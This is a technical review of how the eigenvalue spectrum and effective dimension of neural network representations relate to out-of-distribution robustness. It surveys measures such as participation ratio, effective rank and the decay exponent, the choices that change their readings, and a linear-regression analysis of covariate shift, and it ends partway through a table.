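# Effective dimensionality and the spectrum of learned representations as predictors of out-of-distribution robustness

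## Representations, variance and distribution shift

Effective dimensionality measures how widely a neural network spreads its internal activity. A trained network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers. Across many inputs, those numbers may vary along a handful of directions or along hundreds. This spread can be computed from the network and some of its ordinary data, so it might help predict how well the network will cope when the data change, because the pictures get blurry or come from another hospital, or because the categories are new. The findings so far conflict, with networks whose activity is widely spread doing better in some experiments and those with concentrated activity doing better in others.

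### From activations to a spectrum

Each layer of a network produces a vector of activations, one number per unit. The *representation* of an input is this vector at a chosen layer, usually the last one before the output. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) use this layer in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* because the network's final decision is only a linear readout from it, a weighted sum of the activations for each class. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the vector has 2,048 entries, so a photograph becomes a point in a 2,048-dimensional space and a dataset becomes a cloud of points.

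The covariance matrix describes the shape of that cloud. Take the representations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of $n$ inputs, subtract their mean $\bar z$, and average the products:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \bar z)(z_i - \bar z)^\top$$

The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances of individual units. Each off-diagonal entry is the covariance of two units, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. An eigenvector of $\Sigma$ is a direction $v$ that the matrix only scales, so that $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the cloud along that direction. The list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, is the *spectrum*.

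Suppose a representation has two units, each with variance 1. If they vary independently, the cloud of activations is round and both eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1. If their covariance is 0.9, the cloud is a thin ellipse with eigenvalues of 1.9 along the diagonal, where both units rise together, and 0.1 across it, where one rises as the other falls. Total variance is 2 in both cases, and the two clouds look the same if you examine one unit at a time. But the second cloud has 95% of its variance in one direction, so it is nearly one-dimensional. Effective dimension is an umbrella term for the various numbers that measure how variance is spread across directions.

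The spectrum is computed without labels, so the long axis of the elongated cloud might correspond to the brightness of the photograph and the short one to whether there is a cat in it. The points may come from the whole dataset or from a single class (the *class manifold*), and the two spectra can differ, since a network can map each class to a tight cluster while spreading the clusters in many directions.

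### What can change

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they arise in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not. OOD data vary widely, and results for one kind often do not hold for another.

Corrupting images is the easiest way to produce a distribution shift. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions include blur, snow and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C is a smaller version built the same way from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. Both keep the classes of the original datasets.

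Accuracy can fall even when researchers collect new test images by nearly the same procedure. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) repeated the procedures behind the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images, although none had been artificially corrupted. The paper concludes that the new images were slightly harder, not that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test sets. The later, more accurate models had seen the most tuning, yet they lost less accuracy than the early ones.

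A *spurious correlation* is a regularity that helps on the training data and then fails or reverses. The usual benchmark is Waterbirds, where most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a network can classify most of the training images correctly from the background alone. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that ordinary training gave 57.3% accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy falls further when the correlation fully reverses. In a two-class demonstration in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave about 99% accuracy before the shift and 14% after it, while a classifier restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both.

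A network has no output for classes it was not trained on, so the standard way to test it on them is to freeze it and train a new linear classifier, a *linear probe*, on its representations of the new data. Chou and colleagues, for example, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and probed them on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes do not overlap with the original ten. If the network has discarded the information that separates two of the new classes, the probe cannot recover it and will confuse them.

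Distribution shift can also lower accuracy on text. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the SNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on other datasets of sentence pairs. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, which draws on more varied genres. It scored 49.7%, about chance, on PAWS, where the paired sentences share most of their words whether or not they agree in meaning.

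Unlike all of these, adversarial perturbations are chosen by an opponent, who searches for the small change that does the most harm to a particular network on a particular image. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over common kinds of damage, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit. A network can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

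Whether a test set is OOD depends on the training set. The blur and compression in ImageNet-C were new to networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, but the web is full of blurry, compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between datasets by comparing the means and covariances of their representations. ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, a huge collection of web images, while the researchers' own set of deliberately bizarre distortions was about 70 from it. A web-trained model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it saw similar distortions in training.

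### Accuracy after the shift and accuracy lost

There are two obvious ways to score a model under shift. *OOD accuracy* is its accuracy on the shifted data. The *OOD gap* is its ID accuracy minus its OOD accuracy, in other words what the shift cost. These sound interchangeable, and they are not. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an invented pair of models:

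| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

A has a much smaller gap than B, and Taori and colleagues would call it more robust. B would still be the better choice for deployment on the shifted data because its OOD accuracy is slightly higher.

The accuracy gap and OOD accuracy can also rank real models differently. In the ImageNet re-collection experiment by Recht and colleagues, the accuracy of Fisher vectors, a technique older than deep networks, fell from 35.1% on the original test set to 24.1% on the new one, a gap of 11.0 points. The deep network VGG-19 fell from 74.2% to 61.9%, a gap of 12.3 points. Fisher vectors have the smaller gap, but their OOD accuracy is less than half that of VGG-19. A classifier that guesses at random has no gap. A claim that low dimension "improves robustness" may rest on either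 score, and a network that has become uniformly worse can look more robust when judged by the gap.

The accuracy gap means little when the test classes are new, because subtracting probe accuracy on a hundred unfamiliar classes from accuracy on ten familiar ones compares two different tasks. Transfer studies therefore report the probe accuracy itself. Part of the conflict in the literature could come from this choice of score rather than from differences in the spectra.

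### ID accuracy as the baseline

Any proposed predictor of robustness has a cheap rival, namely ordinary test accuracy. On re-collected images the rival is extremely good. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line gives the new CIFAR-10 accuracy from the old one:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

A model with 90% ID accuracy should have about 79% OOD accuracy, and a model with 95% should have about 88%. The better model has both higher OOD accuracy and a smaller gap between the two, so any quantity that simply rises with ID accuracy will correlate with robustness by either measure without adding information beyond ID accuracy.

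Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed in *Accuracy on the Line* that this regularity extends well beyond re-collected test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large convolutional networks, and plotted OOD against ID accuracy on a probit scale. This scale converts an accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2), which keeps the points from bunching up near 100%. A line through 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10 and its re-collected version had an $R^2$ of 0.995, leaving half a percent of the variation for any other predictor to explain. For satellite images from later years, $R^2$ was 0.984. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data almost always moved it along the line.

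Miller and colleagues also offer a toy model of why this happens. Put two classes at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with round Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has a probit accuracy of exactly $\theta^\top\mu / (\sigma\|\theta\|)$. Now let the shift scale the class means by $\alpha$, scale the noise by $\gamma$, and push the means a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$ of length 1. The new probit accuracy is

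$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|} \;+\; \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any $\theta$ fixed beforehand, so the second term is tiny and shrinks like one over the square root of the dimension. This leaves a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier.

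The argument assumes that the noise is round, with equal variance in every direction, so the spectrum could matter when it is not. If a shift adds 0.5 in every direction to the elongated cloud with variances 1.9 and 0.1, the variance along the long axis grows by about a quarter, while the variance along the short axis grows sixfold. Two classifiers with equal ID accuracy will then differ in OOD accuracy if each relies on a different axis. Miller and colleagues tested a version of this on CIFAR-10. The linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy had an $R^2$ of 0.44 when the added noise was equally strong in all directions, and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images. This shows fairly directly that the shape of a cloud can determine whether ID accuracy is enough to predict OOD accuracy, although the covariance was that of the pixels and not of a representation.

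The linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy fails in other settings too. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports that ImageNet accuracy correlates at 0.99 with accuracy on re-collected images, but only at about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and adversarially chosen photographs. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that on some subsets of the shifted data, higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy.

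A similar relationship holds between the losses of language models (the penalty for assigning low probability to the correct text). *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) found, across more than 6,000 checkpoints, that loss on general text predicts loss on downstream tasks along a smooth curve. The pretraining data determined the curve, and architecture and model size made little difference. If two models have the same pretraining data and similar loss on general text, measuring their representations can therefore do little to improve predictions of their downstream loss, at least on tasks like those studied.

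A fair test must control for ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues use *effective robustness*, the amount by which a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what the line predicts from its ID accuracy. Boglioni and colleagues apply a similar control within a single training run, fitting OOD accuracy to ID accuracy and correlating only the residuals. This standard is hard to meet, even with more information than a spectrum computed from ID data provides. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy on new data from the unlabelled inputs, which an ID spectrum does not use. Across 29 datasets, most of the algorithms did well on artificial corruptions and poorly on natural shifts.

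### Two opposed expectations

There is a good argument for representations that vary along many directions. A linear readout needs at most nine directions to separate ten classes, and if a network trains long enough on those classes, variation along other directions may disappear. This does no harm as long as the task stays the same. But a later task may depend on fur texture or leaf shape, and a probe cannot read out a direction along which the representation no longer varies. Chou and colleagues accept this argument and see low dimension as a symptom of overspecialisation. In their experiments, networks with more compressed class manifolds transferred worse to new classes.

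The argument for few directions is that they give a change in the input fewer ways to affect the decision. An input change can move the representation along any direction in which it responds to the input, and that movement affects the decision if the readout gives the direction any weight. A network that ignores the background, for example, is unaffected when the background changes. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report results consistent with this argument. They linked each CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbours within its class and measured the complexity of the resulting graph, meaning how tangled its links were. Checkpoints with simpler graphs had higher accuracy on re-collected and corrupted images, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between complexity and OOD accuracy.

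Neither result refutes the other. Hazratian and Zia measured the complexity of a neighbour graph, which is related to effective dimension but not identical to it. They also compared checkpoints saved during training, when ID accuracy is normally rising too. Chou and colleagues also looked at corrupted images, where the pattern they found elsewhere did not hold and ID accuracy was the best predictor.

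## How effective dimension is measured

The last-layer spectrum of ResNet-50 has 2,048 eigenvalues. To compare networks, researchers reduce each spectrum to one number, and they do this in at least half a dozen ways. For the same spectrum, the results can differ by a factor of a hundred, and two measures can rank a pair of networks in opposite orders. A claim that one network has a higher dimension than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

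### Counting directions

Most measures start from the share of the total variance along each direction, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. If a cloud has eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the total is 8, so the first direction has half of the variance and each of the others has an eighth.

*Stable rank* is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}$$

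In this example, the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. It depends only on the total and the largest eigenvalue, so replacing the four eigenvalues of 1 with forty of 0.1 would leave it unchanged. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* that NE Sum, another measure in the literature, equals the stable rank as long as the representations have mean zero.

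The *participation ratio* uses every eigenvalue, but squaring gives the large ones more weight:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For the example this is 64/20 = 3.2.

*Effective rank* comes from the entropy of the shares, which is zero if one direction has all the variance and $\ln k$ if $k$ directions share it equally. The exponential turns the entropy back into a count:

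$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The example gives $\exp(\tfrac12\ln 2 + \tfrac12\ln 8) = 4$.

*RankMe* applies the same formula to the singular values of the matrix of representations. If the data have mean zero, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, here 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The shares become one third for the first and one sixth for each of the other four, and the result rises to about 4.8 because taking square roots shrinks the largest value relative to the others. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, instead use "RankMe" for the eigenvalue version, which gives 4.

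Stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank all belong to one family,

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

with $q = 2$ for the participation ratio, $q \to 1$ for effective rank and $q \to \infty$ for stable rank. $D_q$ never rises as $q$ rises. So stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio, which is never larger than effective rank, and all of them equal $k$ when $k$ directions share the variance equally.

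Two cruder measures count eigenvalues using a threshold. *Numerical rank*, as Chou and colleagues compute it, is the number of eigenvalues that are at least a thousandth of the largest. The second is the number of principal components (the eigenvectors, ordered from highest variance to lowest) needed to reach some fraction of the total variance, usually 90%.

The gaps between the measures are modest with five eigenvalues and enormous with a long tail:

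| Measure | Eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 7.5 |
| Participation ratio | 3.2 | 34 |
| Effective rank (eigenvalues) | 4 | 180 |
| RankMe (singular values) | 4.8 | 790 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 5 | 470 |
| Numerical rank | 5 | 1,000 |

The measures can also rank two clouds in opposite orders. A cloud with three equal eigenvalues scores 3 on all of them. It has fewer dimensions than the cloud with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 by participation ratio, but more by stable rank.

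None of these measures depends on the overall size of the cloud, so calling a low-dimensional representation "compressed" doesn't mean its points lie close together. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, had 15 language models write metaphors about twelve topics and turned each metaphor into a vector. Capturing 90% of the variance took 60 to 110 components, depending on the topic. The metaphors about time formed one of the tightest clouds by total variance, since most of them compared time to a river. Yet time ranked in the top two of the twelve topics on both effective rank and participation ratio, because the small amount of remaining scatter was spread across many directions.

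### The power law and the decay exponent

Another way to summarise a spectrum is to describe how fast it falls. If the eigenvalues follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \approx c\, i^{-\alpha}$$

then $\ln \lambda_i = \ln c - \alpha \ln i$, and plotting the logarithm of the eigenvalue against the logarithm of its rank gives a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. With a *decay exponent* of 1 the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first. With an exponent of 2 it is a hundredth, so larger exponents mean lower dimension.

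Interest in this exponent came from neuroscience. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded large populations of neurons in awake mice looking at natural images and found that the variance of the $n$th principal component fell as $1/n$. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the neural scaling persisted when the researchers whitened the images to remove it, which suggests that the neurons did not simply inherit the scaling from the input.

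Why would a brain settle near 1? A flat spectrum makes the most of the available neurons, because no two of them repeat each other. The trouble with a spectrum that is too flat is sensitivity, and a model with a single input shows where the limit lies. Let the input be an angle $\theta$, such as the orientation of a line, and let the representation consist of ever finer waves, with two coordinates for each $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$:

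$$n^{-\alpha/2}\cos n\theta, \qquad n^{-\alpha/2}\sin n\theta$$

As $\theta$ goes round the circle, each coordinate has variance $n^{-\alpha}/2$, so the spectrum is a power law with exponent $\alpha$. Now turn the line slightly. The $n$th pair of coordinates moves at a squared speed of $n^2 \cdot n^{-\alpha}$, and the whole representation moves at a squared speed of

$$\sum_{n} n^{2-\alpha}$$

This sum is finite only if $\alpha > 3$. At or below 3, the finest waves dominate, and with infinitely many neurons the representation is no longer a smooth function of the angle. Stringer and colleagues proved more generally that the critical exponent for inputs with $D$ dimensions is $1 + 2/D$. Natural images vary in so many ways that this exponent is practically 1. On this account, the spectrum of the mouse's code is about as flat as it can be while the code remains smooth.

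Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, accept the mathematics but dispute the conclusion that flatter codes work worse. They calculated the Fisher information of the wave model, which measures how precisely an ideal decoder could recover the input from noisy activity. It rises as the exponent falls towards the critical value and stays constant below it, because the coarse waves are still present and a decoder can concentrate on them. The critical exponent was optimal only when they added a penalty on neural activity. Even extreme sensitivity along some directions is therefore harmless if the readout gives those directions little weight.

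Later work has revised the mouse result. Stringer and colleagues showed mice about 2,800 images twice each to separate the response to an image from random noise, and they fitted the exponent to eigenvalues 11 to 500 out of some 10,000. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2024), Pospisil and Pillow simulated recordings with a known exponent and found that this procedure underestimated it. They then applied their own estimator to the original recordings and found that a broken power law fitted better, with a shallow slope for the early components and a slope about 20% steeper than the critical value for the later ones. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), concludes that the representation is substantially lower-dimensional than the 2019 analysis suggested.

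Results from other species are encouraging but do not settle the exact exponent. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques, but from only 166 neurons and with the estimation method that Pospisil and Pillow criticise. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law in human brain scans that extends over nearly four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions.

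Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022) brought the exponent to machine learning in *α-ReQ*, as a test of representation quality that needs no labels. They fitted a straight line to the log-log spectrum of a trained network and argued that the exponent should be neither too large nor too small. They argued that a large exponent slows training, because gradient descent learns along each direction at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. With 1,000 directions and an exponent of 1, the slowest direction takes about a thousand times as long to learn as the fastest, and with an exponent of 2 it takes about a million times as long. Their argument against small exponents relies on an upper bound on test error that grows with the share of variance in the tail of the spectrum. This is limited evidence, since the true error can lie far below the bound.

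An exponent of 1 is also special in an earlier theorem about linear regression, but only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. The smoothness theorem has a similar restriction, because a real layer has finitely many units and a finite sum of waves is smooth whatever the exponent, though it may still be very sensitive to small changes in the input.

A good exponent does not guarantee a good representation. Random noise with the right variances would have an exponent of exactly 1 and be useless for classification. *α-ReQ*, a plain-language summary from Mila, the Quebec institute where several of the researchers work, describes the exponent as a necessary but not sufficient condition. Even "necessary" looks strong now. Arputharaj and colleagues plotted the spectra of real vision models with about a thousand units, and many were nearly flat for most of their length and then dropped sharply,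 so a single slope describes them badly.

### Curved lines and nearest neighbours

The measures so far describe a cloud's spread along straight directions, so they can overstate the dimension of a curved cloud. In the wave model with 100 frequencies and an exponent of 0, all the waves are equally strong. The representation then has 200 coordinates with equal variance and a participation ratio of 200. But a single number, $\theta$, determines the position of every point, so the points lie on a one-dimensional curve that bends enough to spread equally across all 200 directions. With an exponent of 3, the same construction has a participation ratio of only 2.8.

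*Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curved surface itself. The usual estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second nearest, $r_2$. If the points have roughly even density at that scale and the surface has $m$ dimensions, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ exceeds any value $x \geq 1$ with probability $x^{-m}$. On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions only about one point in a thousand does, because there is so much more room just beyond the first neighbour. Maximising the likelihood over $n$ points gives

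$$\hat m = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}$$

The method works only if neighbours are close enough for the surface between them to be nearly flat. On the line with 100 frequencies, the sampled points must be much closer together than the shortest wavelength. Arputharaj and colleagues note that the estimator somewhat underestimates dimension above about 20. In their tests, estimates from different batches of images typically varied by 7.6%.

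Which notion matters depends on the question. A linear probe can use the highly curved line's 200 coordinates to divide the circle of angles into many separate segments. Intrinsic dimension is closer to the number of underlying factors that vary in the data. A network can therefore have both a low intrinsic dimension and a high participation ratio, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

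### Dimension relative to a task

The spectrum of a class manifold does not depend on where the other classes are, although their positions largely determine whether a classifier can tell the classes apart. Chou and colleagues therefore prefer a measure from the GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency) framework, which derives dimension from how hard it is to separate the classes.

The convex hull of a class is the smallest convex region containing all of its representations. When the hulls of two classes are projected onto a random subspace with $N'$ dimensions, a linear classifier can usually still separate them if $N'$ is large, but usually cannot if $N'$ is very small. The *critical number of neurons*, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest $N'$ at which separation succeeds with probability at least one half. A low value means that the classes are easy to separate even in a random,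 low-dimensional projection. A support vector machine, by contrast, looks for the single best boundary in the full space.

Nobody has to run all those projections, because the theory supplies a formula. Draw a random vector $t$ with independent standard normal entries. Then choose one point from each region, $s^1$ and $s^2$, so that the plane they span captures as much of $t$ as possible. The critical number is the average squared length of the captured part:

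$$N_{\text{crit}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\max_{s^1,\, s^2} \left\| \text{proj}_{\text{span}(s^1, s^2)}\, t \right\|^2\right]$$

The maximising points are the *anchor points*. Repeating the draw gives a whole distribution of them, concentrated on the parts of each class that matter most for separation. They play the role that support vectors play in a support vector machine. The average anchor point of a class is its centre, and what remains after subtracting the centre is the variation within the class. Splitting the anchor points in this way turns the formula into

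$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\left(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\right)}$$

where $P$ is the number of classes. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ measures how many directions the within-class variation covers, and for uncorrelated random spheres it equals the dimension of the sphere. The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the size of that variation relative to the centres. With two classes, a dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ of 0.9, the critical number is about 11. Halving the dimension brings it down to 5.6, and halving the radius instead brings it down to 4.4.

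Utility lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the network has compressed its classes more than was needed to separate them. Suppose that both classes shrink towards single points. The radius goes to zero, so $1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}$ grows without limit. But $N_{\text{crit}}$ cannot fall below 2, the average squared length of a random vector's projection onto a plane, so utility has to fall towards zero to balance the equation.

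In this formula, a lower dimension makes the classes at hand easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues treat it as a warning sign for transfer to new classes. They sampled 50 points per class, analysed the classes in pairs, and found $D_{\text{eff}}$ between about 8 and 12 for ImageNet networks in the ResNet and RegNet families. These values are on their own scale and can't be meaningfully compared with an effective rank in the hundreds.

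### What changes a reading

Two laboratories can apply the same formula to the same network and get different effective dimensions, because the result also depends on several choices that papers often mention only in an appendix.

The simplest choice is whether to subtract the mean. Many networks end in units that cannot go below zero, so the average representation lies far from the origin. Suppose a cloud of points with covariance eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has its mean 6 units from the origin along the first direction. Without centring, the squared distance adds 36 to the first eigenvalue, and the participation ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.2 even though the spread of the points is the same.

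Rescaling can also change the effective dimension, unless it multiplies everything by the same factor. Two independent units with variances of 100 and 1 have a participation ratio of 1.02. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation raises the ratio to 2. Scaling every representation to length 1, another common step, can also change the spectrum.

The number of images puts a ceiling on the result, since $n$ centred points have at most $n - 1$ non-zero eigenvalues. The distortion begins well before the ceiling. For Gaussian data, the participation ratio measured from $n$ points is roughly

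$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

A cloud with a true effective dimension of 1,000 has an estimated dimension of 500 when measured from a thousand images and 48 when measured from fifty. A cloud with a true value of 500 has an estimate of about 45 from fifty images, so the two are almost indistinguishable at that sample size. The ImageNet validation set also has fifty images per class. Rankings may still be correct when the absolute values are wrong. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* reports a similar check that varied the number of neurons instead of images. Dropping some of the 61 or 81 recorded neurons did not change how three types of film ranked by dimension, measured as the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance.

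The width of the layer has a similar effect. If eigenvalues fall as $1/i$, going from 1,000 units to 2,000 raises the effective rank from 180 to about 280, while the decay exponent stays at 1. Dividing by the number of units overcorrects, because the effective rank less than doubles. A wide network can therefore have a higher effective rank but a lower normalised effective rank than a narrow network with the same exponent.

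The measurement also depends on the choice of layer. Agrawal and colleagues found exponents mostly below 1 in the intermediate layers of convolutional networks and mostly above 1 in those of vision transformers, while the deepest layers of both were close to 1. RankMe originally applied to the output of a projector, a small network on top of the main one during self-supervised training (training without labels). Developers usually discard the projector before releasing a model, so Arputharaj and colleagues had to measure the layer beneath it. Language models produce a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must also choose which vectors to use. Li and colleagues use the vector of the last token in each text.

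A few very large directions can dominate most of the measures. If the first eigenvalue in the example rises from 4 to 100, the participation ratio drops from 3.2 to 1.1, even though the other four eigenvalues are unchanged. RankMe drops only to 2.7, and the numerical rank stays at 5. Such large directions probably should not have so much influence. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from the representations of OLMo-2-7B, a language model, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

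The decay exponent is sensitive to the same end of the spectrum. Fitting a line to all five eigenvalues in the original example gives an exponent of 0.82, and leaving out the first gives 0. Real spectra are longer but have the same problem. On one dataset of flower photographs, Arputharaj and colleagues found that the correlation between exponent and accuracy was about +0.3 when they fitted nearly the whole spectrum and about −0.3 when they stopped halfway. They saw no theoretical reason to prefer either range.

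The most consequential choice is probably whether to pool the classes. For example, a network might map ten classes to ten equally spaced points, with a tiny amount of noise that is equal in all 2,048 directions. Pooling the classes gives nine large, equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of about 9. Within any one class, only the noise remains, so the participation ratio is 2,048 given enough images. Chou and colleagues compute the participation ratio within each class and then average, whereas Arputharaj and colleagues pool all the images. The two methods can therefore give opposite results without contradicting each other.

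### Weights and the Hessian

Some papers use the same terms for objects other than representations, such as weight matrices. A weight matrix's stable rank and effective rank depend only on its singular values, so computing them does not require running the network on data. They describe what a layer could pass on, which can differ from what it passes on for a given dataset. For example, a layer whose weight matrix is the five-by-five identity has a stable rank of 5, but if its inputs vary along only one direction, so do its outputs.

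"Effective dimensionality" can also refer to the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to the network's parameters. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move in each direction. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, use the formula

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

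where $z$ is a positive constant. A direction with curvature far above $z$ counts as nearly 1, and one far below it counts as nearly 0, so the sum is roughly the number of parameter directions that the data have pinned down. Unlike the participation ratio, it depends on scale. With $z = 1$, eigenvalues of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.8, and multiplying them all by ten gives 4.6. Khachaturov and Mullins report that networks with lower values resist adversarial attacks better. Their result concerns the curvature of the loss, and a network could have few sharply curved parameter directions while spreading its activations over many.

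## What a distribution shift does to a linear readout

The effect of a distribution shift can be calculated exactly for linear regression on frozen representations. The calculation supports both expectations about dimension, because extra directions can either protect a readout or ruin it, depending on a quantity that the spectrum does not contain.

### The error formula

Suppose that a frozen network gives every input a fixed representation, with mean zero across the training data. Let $z_i$ be its coordinate along the $i$th eigenvector of the training covariance, with variance $\lambda_i$. The label is a weighted sum of these coordinates plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

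$$y = \sum_i w_i z_i + \varepsilon$$

Theorists call the training distribution the *source* and the shifted one the *target*. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the true weights $w_i$ stay the same. The target variance along direction $i$ is $\lambda'_i$, and we assume for now that source and target share eigenvectors.

Least squares estimates the weights from $n$ source examples. Each weight is a slope, and noisy points pin down a slope well only if they are widely spaced. The estimate $\hat w_i$ therefore misses $w_i$ by a random amount with variance of about $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_i)$. On a target input the prediction is off by $\sum_i (\hat w_i - w_i) z_i$. The errors in different weights are uncorrelated, so their squares add up, each multiplied by the target variance in its direction:

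$$\text{excess target error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i \frac{\lambda'_i}{\lambda_i}$$

The excess error is the mean squared error beyond the label noise, which no predictor can avoid. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives the exact version for Gaussian data with $p$ directions, with $n - p - 1$ in place of $n$. This version does not require shared eigenvectors either, as long as $\lambda'_i$ is the target variance along the $i$th *source* eigenvector.

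With five directions, 100 training examples and a noise variance of 1, every variance ratio is 1 when there is no shift, so the error is 5/100 = 0.05 whatever the spectrum. If four directions keep a variance of 1 while the fifth goes from 0.01 to 1, the fifth ratio is 100 and the error rises to (4 + 100)/100 = 1.04. (The exact Gaussian version divides by 94 and gives 1.11.) The readout's fifth weight was very inaccurate, but this added little error in training because the inputs barely varied along that direction. Testing on more source data would therefore not have exposed the problem.

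Effective dimension would not have revealed it either. The source spectrum has a participation ratio of 4.02, and without the fifth direction the ratio would be exactly 4.

For plain least squares, the source spectrum alone gives no information about the target error. Multiplying the fifth coordinate by ten raises the participation ratio of the source from 4.02 to 5, and the coordinate's variance is then 1 in the source and 100 in the target. Least squares divides the coordinate's weight by ten to compensate, so every prediction stays the same and the target error is still 1.04.

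### Keeping or dropping a direction

A readout that ignored the fifth direction would avoid the badly estimated weight, but it would also lose any signal the direction carries. That loss is $w_5^2\lambda'_5$, which is 0 if the true weight is 0 and 4 if the true weight is 2.

| Readout | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all five directions | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| Drops the fifth, true weight 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
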